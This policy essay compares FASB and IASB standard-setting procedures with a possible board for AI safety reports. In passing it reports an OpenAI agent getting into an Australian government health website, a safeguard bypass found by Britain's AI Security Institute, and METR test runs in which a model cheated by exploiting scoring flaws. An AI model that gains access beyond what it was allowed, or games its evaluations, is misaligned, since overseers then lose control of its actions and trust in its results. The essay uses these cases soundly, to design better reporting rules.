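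AI reporting resembles accounting least in the evidence available to outsiders. An auditor can check a company's cash balance with its bank, which keeps its own record, but nobody outside an AI developer routinely holds a second copy of its test results. Gadinis notes that some outsiders do get access to models. Britain's AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before release, found a way to defeat its safeguards across the board and published the result, and METR spent a month with unreleased models at four companies. But the Council's authors say that such access comes at the company's discretion, one release at a time and under a non-disclosure agreement. An evaluator that wants further access therefore has a reason to be careful about what it writes in a comment letter.

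Some of the evidence can never go into a public record. The Council paper points out that no FINRA examination has ever produced information that was itself a national security asset, but that tests of frontier models soon will. A board might therefore have to base a requirement on findings it can't show to most commenters.

Experts are also moving to the companies that prepare the reports. The Carnegie study of SB 53 notes that one of its authors, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, is now at Anthropic, and one of its advisers, Dean Ball, is now at OpenAI. Cuéllar also helped lead the earlier California report. These moves are no reason to distrust what they wrote, but a board looking for members who understand the subject and have no ties to a developer will have few candidates, and its own staff will receive job offers from developers.

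One incident shows how the imbalance affects users. In 2026 an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government health website, which included a portal for statistics from Medicare, the country's public health insurer. The government reviewed the case and called the incident unacceptable and the disclosure inadequate. It accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations, including one to consider requiring companies to report such behaviour within a fixed time.

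## Choosing the problem: agenda consultations and discussion papers

Australia's government took up incident reporting after an agent had got into one of its websites. A standard setter should find gaps in reporting rules earlier and decide which deserve a rule. Dennis Beresford, who chaired FASB at the time, wrote in 1993 that setting the agenda was the most important decision the board made. A topic that stays off the agenda never reaches an exposure draft, so nobody gets to write a comment letter about it.

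### How a topic reaches the IASB's agenda

The IASB publishes a request for information about its work plan, the list of projects it is pursuing, at least every five years. It normally allows at least 120 days for replies. It mainly seeks views on the direction and balance of its work, including the criteria it uses to choose projects. It can also ask which reporting problems are most pressing and which stalled projects it should drop. The trustees of the IFRS Foundation may consider the agenda but cannot determine it.

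A consultation only produces candidates. Before the board starts a project to write or amend a standard, it looks mainly at what users of accounts need, and also at what the information would cost companies to prepare. It considers:

- whether companies report a type of transaction or activity poorly;
- how important the matter is to users;
- which types of company it affects, and whether it is more common in some countries;
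- how pervasive or acute it is likely to be for those companies.

The board may start a project only if it expects the benefits to outweigh the costs. It then votes in public, and a simple majority of the members present is enough. Nine of the 14 members make a quorum, so as few as five votes can start a project, although the later exposure draft will need nine. A simple majority can also end a project. When the board drops a major project, it publishes a summary of the work and its reasons. The rules on consultations do not similarly require the board to explain, topic by topic, why it did not take up a suggestion.

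The IASB can also add projects between consultations, but it must first consult its advisory council and a forum of other standard setters about any major project that was not in the last consultation. If its members all agree, the Monitoring Board of securities regulators can refer an urgent matter to the IASB, which must report back on its response, usually within 30 days. The IASB may refuse but must explain why. An AI board could give public authorities the same right after a serious incident, so that they get a prompt, reasoned answer while the board keeps control of the standard.

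### Who decides at FASB

FASB's trustees have twice changed the rule on who sets the board's agenda. Until July 2008 a majority of the board set it. The trustees then gave that power to the chair so that FASB could respond faster to pressing issues. Hamilton (2008) reports that two large accounting firms had objected: Ernst & Young considered control of the agenda too powerful a tool for any one person, however talented, and Grant Thornton said the change would not help an independent board set high-quality standards. In 2013 the trustees restored the majority vote and required the board to hold it in public. The Journal of Accountancy quotes the Foundation's president as saying that the public would learn more about the factors behind each decision.

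So the full board now decides which projects to take on, but the chair still decides what the staff research. In its report on the 2021 consultation, FASB (2022) explains that only projects on its technical agenda can lead to a standard, and that a majority of the board must approve every addition or removal. The chair alone chooses the projects on a separate research agenda, where the staff gather the information that the board will use when it votes. The board can reject a topic that the chair has had researched, but it will find it harder to take up one that nobody has researched.

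FASB applies three criteria to a proposed project. The project must address a "sufficiently pervasive need" to improve the rules, have a workable solution whose expected benefits justify its costs, and have a scope the board can define.

A request from Daniel Tinkelman, an accounting professor at Brooklyn College, failed the first criterion. In 2024 he asked FASB to revise the rules for personal financial statements, which lenders often ask individuals to provide. He cited New York State's civil fraud case against Donald Trump, who testified that the rules were so flexible that he considered his own statements "worthless". CFO Dive reports that FASB's staff doubted the problem was pervasive and noted that most respondents to the 2025 consultation gave it a low priority. The board voted against the project in 2026. One member said the existing rules already offered solutions and a stricter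 measure would be more complex and costly. Tinkelman replied that lenders had long wanted these statements. The board may well have been right, but the low ranking is weak evidence, because most companies and their auditors have no reason to care about a document that individuals prepare for banks.

A problem can qualify under the IASB's test if it is either pervasive or acute, which is an advantage for AI reporting rules. A dangerous AI failure might happen once, at one company, and a board that looked only for widespread problems could reasonably exclude it.

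### What people asked for in 2021

Before FASB opened its 2021 agenda consultation, its staff and board members met more than 200 people, over 70 of them investors. They suggested more than 40 topics. The staff used the suggestions to write an invitation to comment, which was open from 24 June to 22 September.

FASB received 522 responses. In 445 of them, respondents wrote only about digital assets such as bitcoin and recommended that companies report them at fair value, roughly the current market price. FASB left these out when it ranked respondents' priorities so that one subject would not dominate the ranking. Investors were the largest group among the other 77.

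| Type of respondent | Share of the 77 broader responses |
|---|---|
| Investors | 29% |
| Preparers | 21% |
| Practitioners, mainly accounting firms | 19% |
| Trade groups | 14% |
| Others, including academics and individuals | 17% |

Investors were the largest group of respondents only if preparers and trade groups are counted separately. Together, those two made up 35% of the responses, and FASB said the trade groups spoke for preparers and practitioners. Still, FASB said that investors' participation had more than quadrupled since its previous consultation in 2016, and they got much of what they wanted. Above all, they wanted companies to break down the large totals in their accounts. The board refocused one existing project on income statement expenses and another on income tax details. By the end of June 2022, all seven of the investors' top priorities were on either the technical or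 the research agenda.

The board also added technical projects on digital assets, environmental credits and software costs. The 445 letters may have helped the digital assets project, but respondents of every type had asked for it too.

In February 2022 the chief accountant of the SEC, which oversees FASB, issued a statement stressing the importance of reaching investors through the consultation. A year later, *Accounting Standard Setting in a Rapidly Evolving Business Environment* (Munter 2023), by the SEC's chief accountant, reported that FASB had reordered its agendas, largely around the priorities of investors and other stakeholders. It is hard to say how much of this FASB would have done anyway. But investors had the support of a regulator that could withdraw its recognition of FASB, and users of AI safety reports would have no such support under a voluntary body.

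### What the board took up after 2025

For its next consultation, FASB again met more than 200 people and then published an invitation to comment in January 2025. According to its *Agenda Consultation* (2025), FASB had received 129 responses by the end of August, counting outreach and advisory group meetings as well as letters. Participants included companies, accounting firms, investors, academics and other standard setters.

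CFO Dive reports that at the board's first meeting on the results, the staff named three topics that respondents had consistently put first: hedge accounting, alternative funding arrangements, and how the rules for combining related companies' accounts interact with other transactions. Hedge accounting is an optional method that companies use to reduce swings in reported earnings when they manage risks such as changes in interest rates. The chair, Richard Jones, promised a public vote on every topic. This is better than a general summary of feedback because the board cannot reject a topic without voting on it in public.

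CFA Institute (2025), an association of investment professionals, had different priorities, including the statement of cash flows, how companies divide their results by business segment, and intangible assets. It told FASB that these were essentially the priorities it had put forward in 2016 and 2021. It considered 34 of the 42 topics in the invitation either highly conceptual or niche. It also noted that several of investors' 2021 priorities, including cash flows and intangibles, were still on the research agenda four years later.

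The board's decisions since then have given preparers several early successes:

- In November 2025 it added a project to simplify the equity method, which companies use to account for certain partnerships and joint ventures. Bloomberg Law's *US Board Adds Project to Streamline Equity Method of Accounting* (2025) describes this as a top priority for preparers, some of whom had called the method complicated and costly.
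- In February 2026 it voted unanimously for a short project on hedge accounting. Banks and insurers had asked for changes, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Accounting Rules on Risk Management Set for Rethink by US Board* (2026). The board also planned further work in the medium and long term, as Deloitte's *FASB Holds February 25 Meeting* (2026) explains.
- In March 2026 it agreed to clarify which financial instruments count as debts and which as equity, after accounting groups complained that the rules were too complex. The board had dropped a related project in 2022, as Bloomberg Law's *Crypto, Equity Accounting Among Top Agenda Requests for US Board* recalls.

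Progress on cash flows was slower. The chair put the subject on the research agenda in June 2022. Four years later, board members still disagreed about what the research should cover, according to Bloomberg Law's *Accounting Board Debates Next Steps for Cash Flow Rules Research* (2026). Some wanted to look at replacing the cash flow statement for banks, while others preferred a project covering many industries. Deloitte's *FASB Holds June 11 Meeting* (2026) records that at the same meeting the board declined projects on earnings per share and several non-profit topics, but made no decision on cash flows.

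This does not prove that preparers captured the agenda, since investors had won two large projects after 2021 and may also benefit from a better hedge accounting rule. A more likely explanation is that the criteria favour requests that give the board a defined scope and a workable solution. A bank that applies a rule every quarter can tell the board which paragraph causes trouble and how to fix it. An investor who finds the cash flow statement unhelpful has identified a real need, but the board still has to work out the remedy. An AI board with similar criteria should have its staff develop users' requests into proposals before comparing them with developers' requests.

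Even an organised group of users can struggle to find out what its members want. In April 2025, CFA Institute emailed a survey to 24,931 portfolio managers and analysts. It received 212 responses (0.85%), of which only 107 were complete. FASB has learned to approach users rather than wait for them to write. Its staff had more than 400 contacts with investors in the year to June 2025, and FASB initiated nearly all of them (Bramwell, 2025, *FASB Releases 2025 Investor Outreach Report*).

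### What a consultation does for the board

An agenda consultation also affects how people see the board. The IASB held its first in 2011, after the IFRS Foundation's trustees amended its constitution to require one. More than 240 people and organisations responded, and many asked for a period of calm after a decade of continual change. In *On the IASB's Construction of Legitimacy* (2017), Christoph Pelger and Nicole Spieß treated the consultation as a case of how the board builds its legitimacy, as well as a way of choosing projects.

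The two purposes can conflict. A board that invites everyone to comment on its priorities gains support from people who feel heard, and some of that support comes even if the board does what it had already planned. With dozens of topics and a divided public, it can usually find respondents who agree with it. An outsider can test for this by comparing the board's plans before the consultation with its agenda afterwards. The comments may have had some effect if the two differ. If they match, the board should be able to point to the arguments that persuaded it to keep its plan, including arguments from people who wanted something else.

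Answering a consultation also takes time. In September 2025 the IASB postponed its fourth agenda consultation until 2027 so that it would coincide with that of the ISSB, the IFRS Foundation's sustainability board. The IFRS Foundation's *Meeting summary* (2025) says this was to reduce the burden on people with an interest in both boards' standards. The change should especially help users, who have the fewest staff to write responses. But the delay also causes a problem for some of them. CFA Institute had designed its 2025 survey to serve for the IASB's consultation too, and the answers will be about two years old when the IASB asks for them. Answers that old could be useless on a subject that changes as fast as AI.

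### From a topic to a defined problem

Once a topic is on the research programme, the IASB's staff have to establish what is wrong and whether a new rule would help. The board can publish three kinds of document to collect views at this stage.

| Document | Contents | Approval | Normal time for comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discussion paper | The board's analysis, possible approaches and preliminary views, which it has debated in public | Majority of all members, by ballot | At least 120 days |
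| Research paper | Analysis by staff or an outside body, on which the board has formed no view | Majority of members present at a public meeting | At least 120 days |
| Request for information | Questions about a project or a wider consultation | Majority of members present at a public meeting | At least 120 days on the work plan or the review of a standard; 60 on most other matters |

FASB's nearest equivalent to a discussion paper is an invitation to comment on a single subject. One such invitation, *Recognition of Intangibles*, first asked whether there was a case for changing how companies account for assets such as software and brands, and then what the change should be. Respondents can answer at this stage that no new rule is needed, whereas the board has usually rejected that answer by the time it publishes an exposure draft.

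A discussion paper that states the board's preliminary views gives people something definite to criticise, but it also steers them towards the solutions the board already prefers. FASB's 2025 agenda consultation left out the board's views (EY, *FASB staff seeks stakeholder input on future standard-setting agenda*, 2025). For AI safety reports, a research paper may be the best starting point because the IASB's rules allow another organisation to write one at the board's request. A board could ask a group of insurers or hospitals to describe what they can't learn from current reports, and publish their account before any developer has defined the problem.

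The IASB normally publishes a discussion paper before it proposes a major standard. If it already understands the problem and the possible solutions well enough, it may go straight to an exposure draft and explain why. It can rely on a research paper, a request for information or other research.

The board did this in June 2025 with its Amortised Cost Measurement project, which deals with how companies value loans and similar items that they do not carry at market price. It concluded that it had learned enough from earlier post-implementation reviews and additional outreach. This was a sensible use of the exception, since companies and investors had years of experience with the existing rules and had already told the board what went wrong.

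An AI board could not say the same about its first standard, because no common reporting standard exists yet and there would be no reviews to draw on. Developers' published reports and experience would provide some evidence, but only from preparers. If the board skipped the discussion paper on that basis, it would be accepting the developers' account of the problem without confirmation from users.

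### Consultative groups and their balance

For a major project, the IASB also considers whether to set up a consultative group, a panel of outsiders who advise it during the project. If it decides not to, it explains why on its website. The Foundation normally advertises for members but may also approach people directly. Each group has written terms of reference, and most meetings are public.

The trustees' oversight committee reviews the proposed membership for a balance of perspectives, including professional background and geography, but the Foundation sets no quotas. FASB's 2011 rule for its main advisory council was slightly firmer. It required at least 20 members and did not allow any profession or occupation to dominate. FASB also has separate committees for investors, small businesses, private companies and non-profit organisations. A separate committee lets users agree on their own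 views before arguing with people who know the rules better.

The IFRS Foundation's staff review every group once a year and report to the board and the committee. In October 2025 they reported that all the IASB's active groups were doing the job it created them for. They based this on surveys of group members, board members and staff, and on discussions with board members. They surveyed nobody outside the groups and the Foundation. The people they surveyed know whether meetings are useful, but are less likely to notice who is missing from the groups.

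Job titles would be a poor guide to balance in an AI group, because researchers and evaluators may depend on a developer for money or access to its models. Members should disclose their funding, access agreements and recent job offers, and the board should publish these disclosures. In the yearly review, reviewers could also ask users outside the group whether it had raised the questions that mattered to them.

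### How the agenda can settle the outcome

If a topic is left out of a consultation document, preparers who oppose it can get their way without persuading anybody. Most people will not think to ask for the topic, and the few who do will look like a minority. CFA Institute invited respondents to its survey to add their own topics, and only a minority did, which shows how strongly a list guides people.

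The way a board states a problem can have the same effect. FASB accepts both poor information for investors and unnecessary cost for companies as reasons to change a rule. In hedge accounting, for example, the obvious remedy for rules that are expensive to apply is to simplify them or let more companies use the method, whereas the remedy may be more disclosure if the problem is that readers cannot tell how well a company manages its risks. A project that starts from cost can go through a flawless consultation without anyone proposing more disclosure, because the staff have asked for comments on cost.

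An AI board might ask, "How can developers summarise their safety tests consistently without revealing dangerous details?" Developers could give useful answers, but the question assumes that they already run the right tests, that a summary is enough, and that secrecy is the main difficulty. A hospital might instead ask, "What would have to be in the report for us to decide not to use this model?" The answer could be a failure rate in ordinary medical work, which a developer's tests for catastrophic risk would never produce. Even two hundred comment letters on the board's question would probably not lead the board to ask the hospital's.

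Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have already started on an agenda for the authority they are planning, in the form of a list of first tasks. Users would probably have chosen some of the same topics, such as incident reports. But the list also includes the companies' earlier voluntary promises, and starting from those promises limits the discussion to what the companies were once willing to offer. Anyone who objects later will have to ask the authority to change its work plan, which is harder than helping to write it.

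A board can make this influence visible by keeping a public register of every suggested topic, showing who first raised it, how the staff reworded it, and what the board decided. If most of the topics that survived came from developers, or if the wording always moved towards the developers' own, outsiders could see it before there was a draft.

### Whom to ask about AI safety reports, and how

The nearest existing practice for AI is the "zero drafts" project, which NIST started in 2025 to speed up AI standards and involve more people in making them. NIST staff choose a topic, collect suggestions from the public, and turn them into a preliminary text called a zero draft. NIST then offers the draft to private standards organisations, which put it through their own procedures. Early topics included the documentation of models and datasets, and the testing and evaluation of AI systems, both directly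 relevant to safety reports. In July 2025 NIST published an outline of a possible testing standard and took comments until 12 September.

Publishing an outline is a good idea. It makes taking part easier, because people can point out a missing heading without mastering a long technical text. They can also still change the structure, which is much harder with a finished draft. But the project starts one step too late to serve as an agenda consultation, because NIST has already chosen the topic. An open invitation to comment also attracts people who already follow AI standards. Many insurers, hospital buyers and members of the public don't, so someone has to seek them out.

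An AI board should therefore consult users before developers, and publish what it heard. It should start with people who recently used a safety report to make a decision, such as a regulator judging whether a developer had kept to its framework, a hospital choosing a model, or an insurer setting a price. They can say what the report lacked. The board should next consult people who bear the risk but never read the reports, through patient groups, unions and local governments, and pay them for their time. It should then consult developers, who can respond to a list of needs instead of supplying one. Developers could fairly complain if the board fixed its agenda before hearing them, so it should publish the users' list as a proposal.

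However, asking these users what they want disclosed will achieve little, because they cannot request records they don't know exist. Few users of AI safety reports have seen a developer's internal test logs. Investors, by contrast, have been reading company accounts for a century, and they mostly ask for finer detail about things companies already report.

The board can begin with the decisions that people would use the reports to make. FASB's 2021 consultation asked investors how a proposed solution would directly influence what they did. An AI board could ask an insurer what finding would make it refuse cover, and the board's staff could then work out which records would contain that finding. The board could also ask officials who dealt with a past incident, such as the intrusion into the Australian health website, what they needed to know on the first day and who already knew it.

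The board could also ask each developer to list the kinds of records it keeps about a model, without disclosing their contents. The list might include tests that the company started and abandoned, warnings from staff, or the results of using the model inside the company. Users could then choose from the list. A developer may leave things out, so the board should compare the lists with one another and show them to former employees and outside evaluators, as far as their confidentiality agreements allow. If four companies list a type of record and a fifth does not, the board can ask the fifth why. Some entries may be too sensitive to publish even as headings, and the board would need a few cleared readers to review those on users' behalf.

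## Publishing a draft standard for comment

Once a board knows what users need, it has to write a requirement precise enough for a company to follow and an auditor to check. It then publishes the proposed text for comment as an exposure draft.

### From staff paper to ballot

The staff first write papers that analyse each issue and recommend an answer. At the IASB, board members debate the papers in public and indicate which alternative they prefer, and a simple majority is enough to guide the staff. These votes are tentative, and a member who loses several of them may still support the whole draft because it would improve on current practice. Members need time to read the papers, so the IFRS Foundation has the staff report each year how many they sent out less than five working days before a meeting, and why.

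When the board has decided the technical points, the staff present another paper that lists the consultation so far, repeats the reasons for any decision not to use a consultative group or fieldwork, and recommends a comment period. The board then votes on whether the staff should prepare the draft for ballot, and members who intend to oppose the draft must say so at that meeting.

The ballot takes place outside the meetings. Members first read one or more versions to check that the wording matches what they decided in public. If they find an unresolved technical point, the staff usually take it back to a public meeting. After the ballot, the staff may make the text clearer but may not change a decision. Outsiders can check this too by comparing the published draft with the summaries of the board's meetings.

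### What a draft contains

An exposure draft has much the same parts as a finished standard, plus an invitation to comment that includes the board's questions. Under its 2011 rules, FASB must include the proposed text, the method of moving to the new rule, a description of its research, and its reasons for accepting some alternatives and rejecting others. The draft also names the members who voted for it and prints the "alternative view" of any who voted against it.

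FASB's *Interim Reporting (Topic 270)* (2024), a draft on what companies disclose in quarterly and other part-year accounts, runs to 146 pages. The summary and 11 questions take up five pages, the amendments 111, and the background, reasons and alternative view 29. A reader with little time should probably start with the alternative view, in which a dissenting board member sets out some of the best objections.

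Board members may disagree about a draft even when none of them dissents. An IASB member cannot dissent from one part of a document and vote for the rest, and the IFRS Foundation deliberately makes it hard to dissent. Members may also vote to publish a draft they have doubts about. Thomson Reuters' *FASB to re-expose proposal on interim disclosure rules for public comment* quotes Christine Botosan, then a FASB member, who suspected that the interim reporting proposals would change practice although FASB intended only to clarify it. She was willing to publish them because she expected to learn enough from the comments to vote on the final standard.

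### Votes and time to comment

| | IASB | FASB |
|---|---|---|
| Votes needed for a draft | Nine on a board of 14; eight on a board of 13 or fewer | Four of seven |
| Normal comment period | At least 120 days | 60 days or longer for a comprehensive change to a major topic |
| Smaller changes | At least 90 days for a package of minor improvements | Usually 25 days or longer; 25 or less for very narrow changes |
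| Narrow and urgent matters | No fewer than 30 days, with the oversight committee's approval | No separate rule |
| Exceptional cases | Less than 30 days, if at least 75% of the trustees agree | Less than 15 days, after consulting the trustees |
| No comment period | Never | Never |

FASB's 2011 rules list its comment periods, mostly as examples of what it would probably choose. To set a period, FASB weighs the complexity of the proposal, the time people need to respond and the urgency of the change.

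At the IASB, an abstention counts as a vote against. Vacancies also make approval harder, since a board reduced to ten members would still need eight votes. According to the SEC Historical Society, FASB first required five votes out of seven, lowered the requirement to four in 1977, raised it back to five in 1991 to slow down controversial standards, and returned to four in 2002.

The threshold matters most to people who would prefer no rule. When FASB needed five votes to publish a draft, opponents could block it by persuading three members; now they need four. In a field without a common standard, blocking a draft leaves each developer free to report as it likes, so a high threshold would favour developers over users. An AI board could require a simple majority to publish a draft and a larger one to issue the standard, so that contested proposals would at least reach the public. However,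 people would spend time commenting on some drafts that had little chance of passing, although the published dissents would warn them.

### A draft with sixteen days for comment

FASB can move quickly, as it did with its new rule on discounts for investment funds' restricted shares. Deloitte's *FASB Holds May 13 Meeting* (2026) records that the board took up the project on 13 May. FASB published a draft on 1 July and accepted comments until 17 July. Lugo (2026) reports in *New U.S. accounting proposal could lower values for shares funds can’t sell* that all seven members voted for it. They had considered letting each fund choose whether to apply a discount, but rejected this because funds would have reported inconsistently. FASB issued the final standard on 9 September. The project took 119 days, one day less than the IASB normally allows for comments alone.

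FASB planned a 15-day comment period for its stock lock-up proposal because the proposal was narrow, according to Bloomberg Government's *Stock Lock-Up Accounting Proposal to Focus on Investment Firms* (2026). That is the shortest period FASB's 2011 rules allow without consulting the trustees. The IASB would have needed the consent of three-quarters of its trustees for a period that short. FASB often allows much longer, such as 138 days for the interim reporting draft.

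Industry groups disagreed about how quickly FASB should act. SIFMA, a trade association for securities firms, urged FASB in *FASB Fair Value Measurement Update* to finish as quickly as possible. The Managed Funds Association (2026), which represents more than 180 fund managers, called the comment period "far too short" for private funds. The reported value of a private fund's holdings can determine its managers' fees and how partners divide the profits, so a mandatory discount could affect contracts signed years ago. The association asked FASB to exclude private funds and study them separately. FASB did not. KPMG's *FASB ASU for investment company fair value reporting* (2026) explains that the standard covers all investment companies. However, they need not apply it until financial years that begin after 15 December 2027, so private funds got more than a year to prepare.

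The Managed Funds Association still sent a detailed letter on the last day. Someone without paid staff would have found this much harder. Suppose, with invented figures, that a good response takes 40 hours and a nurse who volunteers for a patients' group can spare four hours a week. She would have about nine hours in 16 days, 34 in 60 days and 69 in 120 days, so only the longest period would be enough. A company could assign five people and finish in a day. People who follow board meetings also get more time to prepare. FASB made its main decisions on this draft in public on 17 June, which gave those people a month, while everyone else had 16 days.

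A board that cannot give respondents four months can make commenting less work. The IASB may publish a short summary or a webcast with a draft, and may offer a survey for one type of respondent, such as investors. If such a survey cut the nurse's work to eight hours, she could still finish in 16 days, though she would have no time to consult the rest of her group.

### How questions affect who answers

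IASB members do not have to ballot the invitation to comment, so its questions can receive less scrutiny than the proposed text. That is a weakness, because the questions help people decide whether the draft concerns them and whether they know anything useful to the IASB.

In its interim reporting draft, FASB asked whether its list of disclosures was complete, whether its method of compiling the list was right, and how long companies would need to implement the changes. Only one of the 11 questions was about whether the new information would be useful for decisions, and it also covered whether companies could apply the proposed principle. These questions were reasonable for a draft meant to clarify existing rules, but an investor could have answered few of them from experience. According to FASB's own report on its contacts with investors, which Bramwell describes, investors care more about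 the resulting financial reports than about the details of standards, and have little time to give feedback.

If a board asks only how much a disclosure would cost to prepare, preparers can answer from their budgets, but almost nobody else can answer. The board will get detailed evidence of the costs and very little about the benefits, so the proposal will look worse than it is. If the board instead asks which decision the disclosure would change, and how, an insurer or a hospital can answer from its own work without mastering the whole draft.

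Answers to the second kind of question are biased in their own way, because users do not pay for the disclosure and may exaggerate their need for it. The board can reduce this bias by asking users to describe a real decision, including when they made it and what information they lacked. It should also ask preparers about cost, because users may want information that is not worth producing. For each question, the staff should write down who could answer it from direct knowledge. If that is always the preparer, the staff need to add questions that others can answer.

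### A specimen requirement for AI safety reports

AI evaluators already have to choose how to count test runs in which a model cheats, and that choice would suit an exposure draft. A model cheats when it gets credit without doing the task as intended, for instance by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. The choice can change a model's reported time horizon, a measure of the length of task it completes half the time, based on how long a skilled person would need. In its June 2026 post on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR gave time horizons of about 11, 71 or over 270 hours, depending on how it counted the runs with cheating. METR called none of the three figures robust.

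The largest figure, 270 hours, is about 25 times the smallest, 11 hours. A developer that could choose might publish the smaller one to reassure a regulator or the larger one to impress customers. Each way of counting runs in which the model cheated also has a defect. If they count as failures, the result may understate the ability of a model that could have done the task honestly. If they count as successes, the model gets credit for work it did not do. If the evaluator leaves them out and most were on long tasks, the result rests mainly on easier tasks.

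The following text is an illustration. No standard setter has proposed it.

A draft standard could require a developer that reports a model's time horizon to give three results: one that counts cheating runs as failures, one that counts them as successes if they received a passing score, and one that excludes them. The developer would have to present the results together, with equal prominence, and state how many runs there were and how many involved cheating. A cheating run would be one in which the model obtained credit by means that the instructions prohibited or the task's designers did not intend, and the developer would have to explain how it looked for such runs. If the developer or its evaluator considered a result unreliable, the developer would have to say so beside the result and explain why. The standard setter could ask respondents to describe a decision they have made, or expect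 to make, that depends on how long a task a model can complete, and to explain which of the three results would change it and how. It could also ask whether two evaluators with the same records could disagree about which runs involved cheating, and request an example and wording that would resolve the disagreement. Finally, it could ask what it would cost to report three results instead of one, with the cost of finding cheating runs separated from the cost of recalculating the result, and which of this work respondents already do.

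Users can answer the question about decisions, evaluators the one about definitions, and developers the one about cost. Developers would have to do more than call the proposal burdensome. If they already search for cheating, most of the extra cost may come from redoing a calculation.

In its basis for conclusions, the board would have to explain why it chose three results over one. One number is easier to compare, and many readers will remember only the largest of three. The case for three is stronger, because no way of counting is clearly right and the gap between the results shows readers how little the test has established. A dissenting member might reply that the report should omit any number the evaluator does not trust, because people will repeat it without the warning. This objection is serious, and users' answers about their decisions would help the board judge it.

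The specimen also has two weaknesses. A developer could avoid it by not reporting a time horizon, so the board would have to decide separately whether to make the measure compulsory. A developer that searches carelessly for cheating will also find less of it, which would bring the three results closer together and make the test look more reliable. A trial on real records could show how much the thoroughness of the search affects the results.

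### Drafts that are too vague or already settled

A board can avoid objections by proposing very little. Suppose the specimen required only that developers report time horizons "fairly and in context". Developers could welcome it, and users would struggle to explain what was wrong with it. Yet one company could publish 11 hours and another 270 hours for the same model, and both could claim to comply. The dispute would move to private talks between developers and their auditors, where users have no say.

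Leaving a term undefined is sometimes harmless. Deloitte's *FASB Holds June 17 Meeting* (2026) records that FASB chose not to define "contractual sale restriction" in its draft on investment funds, and funds and auditors already know what such contracts look like. Nobody has a similarly settled understanding of what counts as cheating by an AI model. The board's staff can check a draft for vagueness by writing two reports that both comply with it but are as different as possible. If the two reports would lead an insurer to different decisions, the draft needs more precise wording.

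A consultation can also come too late to matter if the board has already agreed the text with preparers. Before publishing a major draft, the IASB normally asks outsiders to check it for unclear or inconsistent wording. These reviewers may include other standard setters, members of consultative groups and people who have given feedback on the project. The IASB does not usually publish their comments, because the reviewers give personal views. Their work is useful, but a request for clarity can change what a rule requires. For example, a developer might suggest defining a cheating run as one that the developer "has confirmed" as cheating. This definition would be clearer, but it would let the developer control how many runs are counted.

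An AI board should therefore include users among these reviewers, publish all the reviewers' comments with the draft, and list who saw it early. The IFRS Foundation already allows its boards to post the review version on the website during the review.

Early contact with preparers does not prove that they settled the text. The Managed Funds Association believed that requests from registered funds, the kind open to ordinary investors, were a major reason for FASB's short deadline. Those funds were preparers asking for a rule they would have to follow. But FASB made its main decisions in public, and the rule protects investors who stay in a fund from losing money to those who leave at an inflated price. A longer comment period would have given others more time to check whether the funds had also shaped the details.

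If the authority that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning writes a reporting standard first, a public board may be tempted to adopt the finished text. The IASB may borrow material from other bodies, but it must put any resulting proposal through its own procedure, even if the other body has already consulted on it. An AI board should follow the same rule. It should also ask respondents what they would want if the developers' text did not exist, because otherwise most will only suggest corrections to it.

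## Who writes comment letters and what the letters change

Researchers have studied comment letters to accounting boards for more than forty years, partly because the boards publish them. They broadly agree about who writes the letters but disagree about whether the letters change the standards.

### Who writes to accounting boards

People who use accounts send very few of the letters. Georgiou (2010), in *The IASB standard-setting process*, gathered these counts from earlier studies.

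| Consultation | Letters | From users | Users' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| FASB's first 100 standards | 13,369 | 239 | 1.8% |
| 14 drafts by the IASB's predecessor, 1989–1992 | 764 | 26 | 3.4% |
| IASB documents, 2002 to mid-2005 | 2,245 | 30 | 1.3% |
| First 18 drafts by the IASB's interpretations committee | 714 | 34 | 4.8% |
| British operating and financial review, 1993 | 104 | 14 | 13.5% |
| US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 | 1,948 | 125 | 6.4% |

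Preparers sent 629 letters on the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, five times as many as investor groups. Users had their largest share in the British consultation, which was about a written report where managers discuss the business. That is mildly encouraging for AI safety reports, which are also mostly prose, but 14 letters are weak evidence.

Jorissen and colleagues studied more than 3,200 letters to the IASB from 2002 to 2006. Preparers sent the most, followed by the accounting profession and national standard setters. These three groups wrote more when a proposal would change the amounts in the accounts, while users, stock exchanges and regulators wrote more about disclosure. A standard for AI safety reports would deal almost entirely with disclosure, so users may be readier to comment on it than they were on the IASB's proposals. Kabir reports that in the same study preparers wrote more about exposure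 drafts than about discussion papers, while the other groups wrote more about discussion papers. An AI board should therefore not treat a developer's silence on a discussion paper as agreement.

Companies are also more likely to write when they expect a rule to bind them. *US comment Letter Writing to the IASB and Evolving SEC Views* (Larson, Myring and Orens, 2022) examined American letters on 148 IASB proposals from 2001 to 2014. Few Americans wrote, but the number rose between 2007 and 2010, when the SEC was considering whether American companies should use the IASB's standards, and fell afterwards. Larger companies were more likely to write and wrote more often. If a voluntary AI body received few letters from developers outside it, the reason might be that they never expected to have to follow its standards. They would then object only once a regulator adopted the standards, when the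 text was already final.

The number of letters also varies by country. On the IASB's lease accounting proposals, Kabir reports 184 letters from the United Kingdom, 81 from Canada and 59 from Australia, compared with 57 from Germany, 44 from France and 32 from Japan. People in the first three countries work in English and are used to private standard setters who consult the public. Few companies comment throughout a project. In another study of the lease project, 58% of the companies that wrote commented on only one of the three consultation documents, and 12% commented on all three. The large audit firms and national standard setters respond much more regularly, so they are often the only outsiders who remember why the board made an earlier decision.

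### Why large companies write and users seldom do

Sutton's comparison of expected gain with cost also explains why larger preparers write more. Suppose again that a good letter costs $20,000 and has a 2% chance of success. Writing pays only for a company that would save more than $1 million. If the requirement costs each company 0.1% of its annual revenue, only companies with revenue above $1 billion will write. A company with revenue of $100 million would save $100,000, so it would not write alone. But fifty such companies could share one letter for $400 each, and each would have an expected gain of $2,000.

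Georgiou, drawing on Sutton, gives several reasons why users are in a weaker position than preparers. An investor spreads money over many companies, so a single accounting rule affects only a small part of its income. Better information rarely brings in cash immediately, and its value is hard to estimate. Preparers are usually richer, and their interests are similar enough for them to form a temporary alliance and share the costs.

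To find out what users did, Georgiou sent a questionnaire to 312 British investment management firms in June 2006, asking about their contact with the IASB since 2001. Sixty-nine replied. Only 14 of them (20%) had sent a comment letter, but 31 (45%) had used at least one method of influencing the board. The most common method, used by 23 firms, was going through a trade association. Seventeen firms had used other methods but sent no letters, so a count of letters would have missed more than half of the active firms. However, active firms were probably more likely to answer the survey. If none of the other 243 firms tried to influence the board, the figures for all 312 would be under 5% for letters and about 10% for any method.

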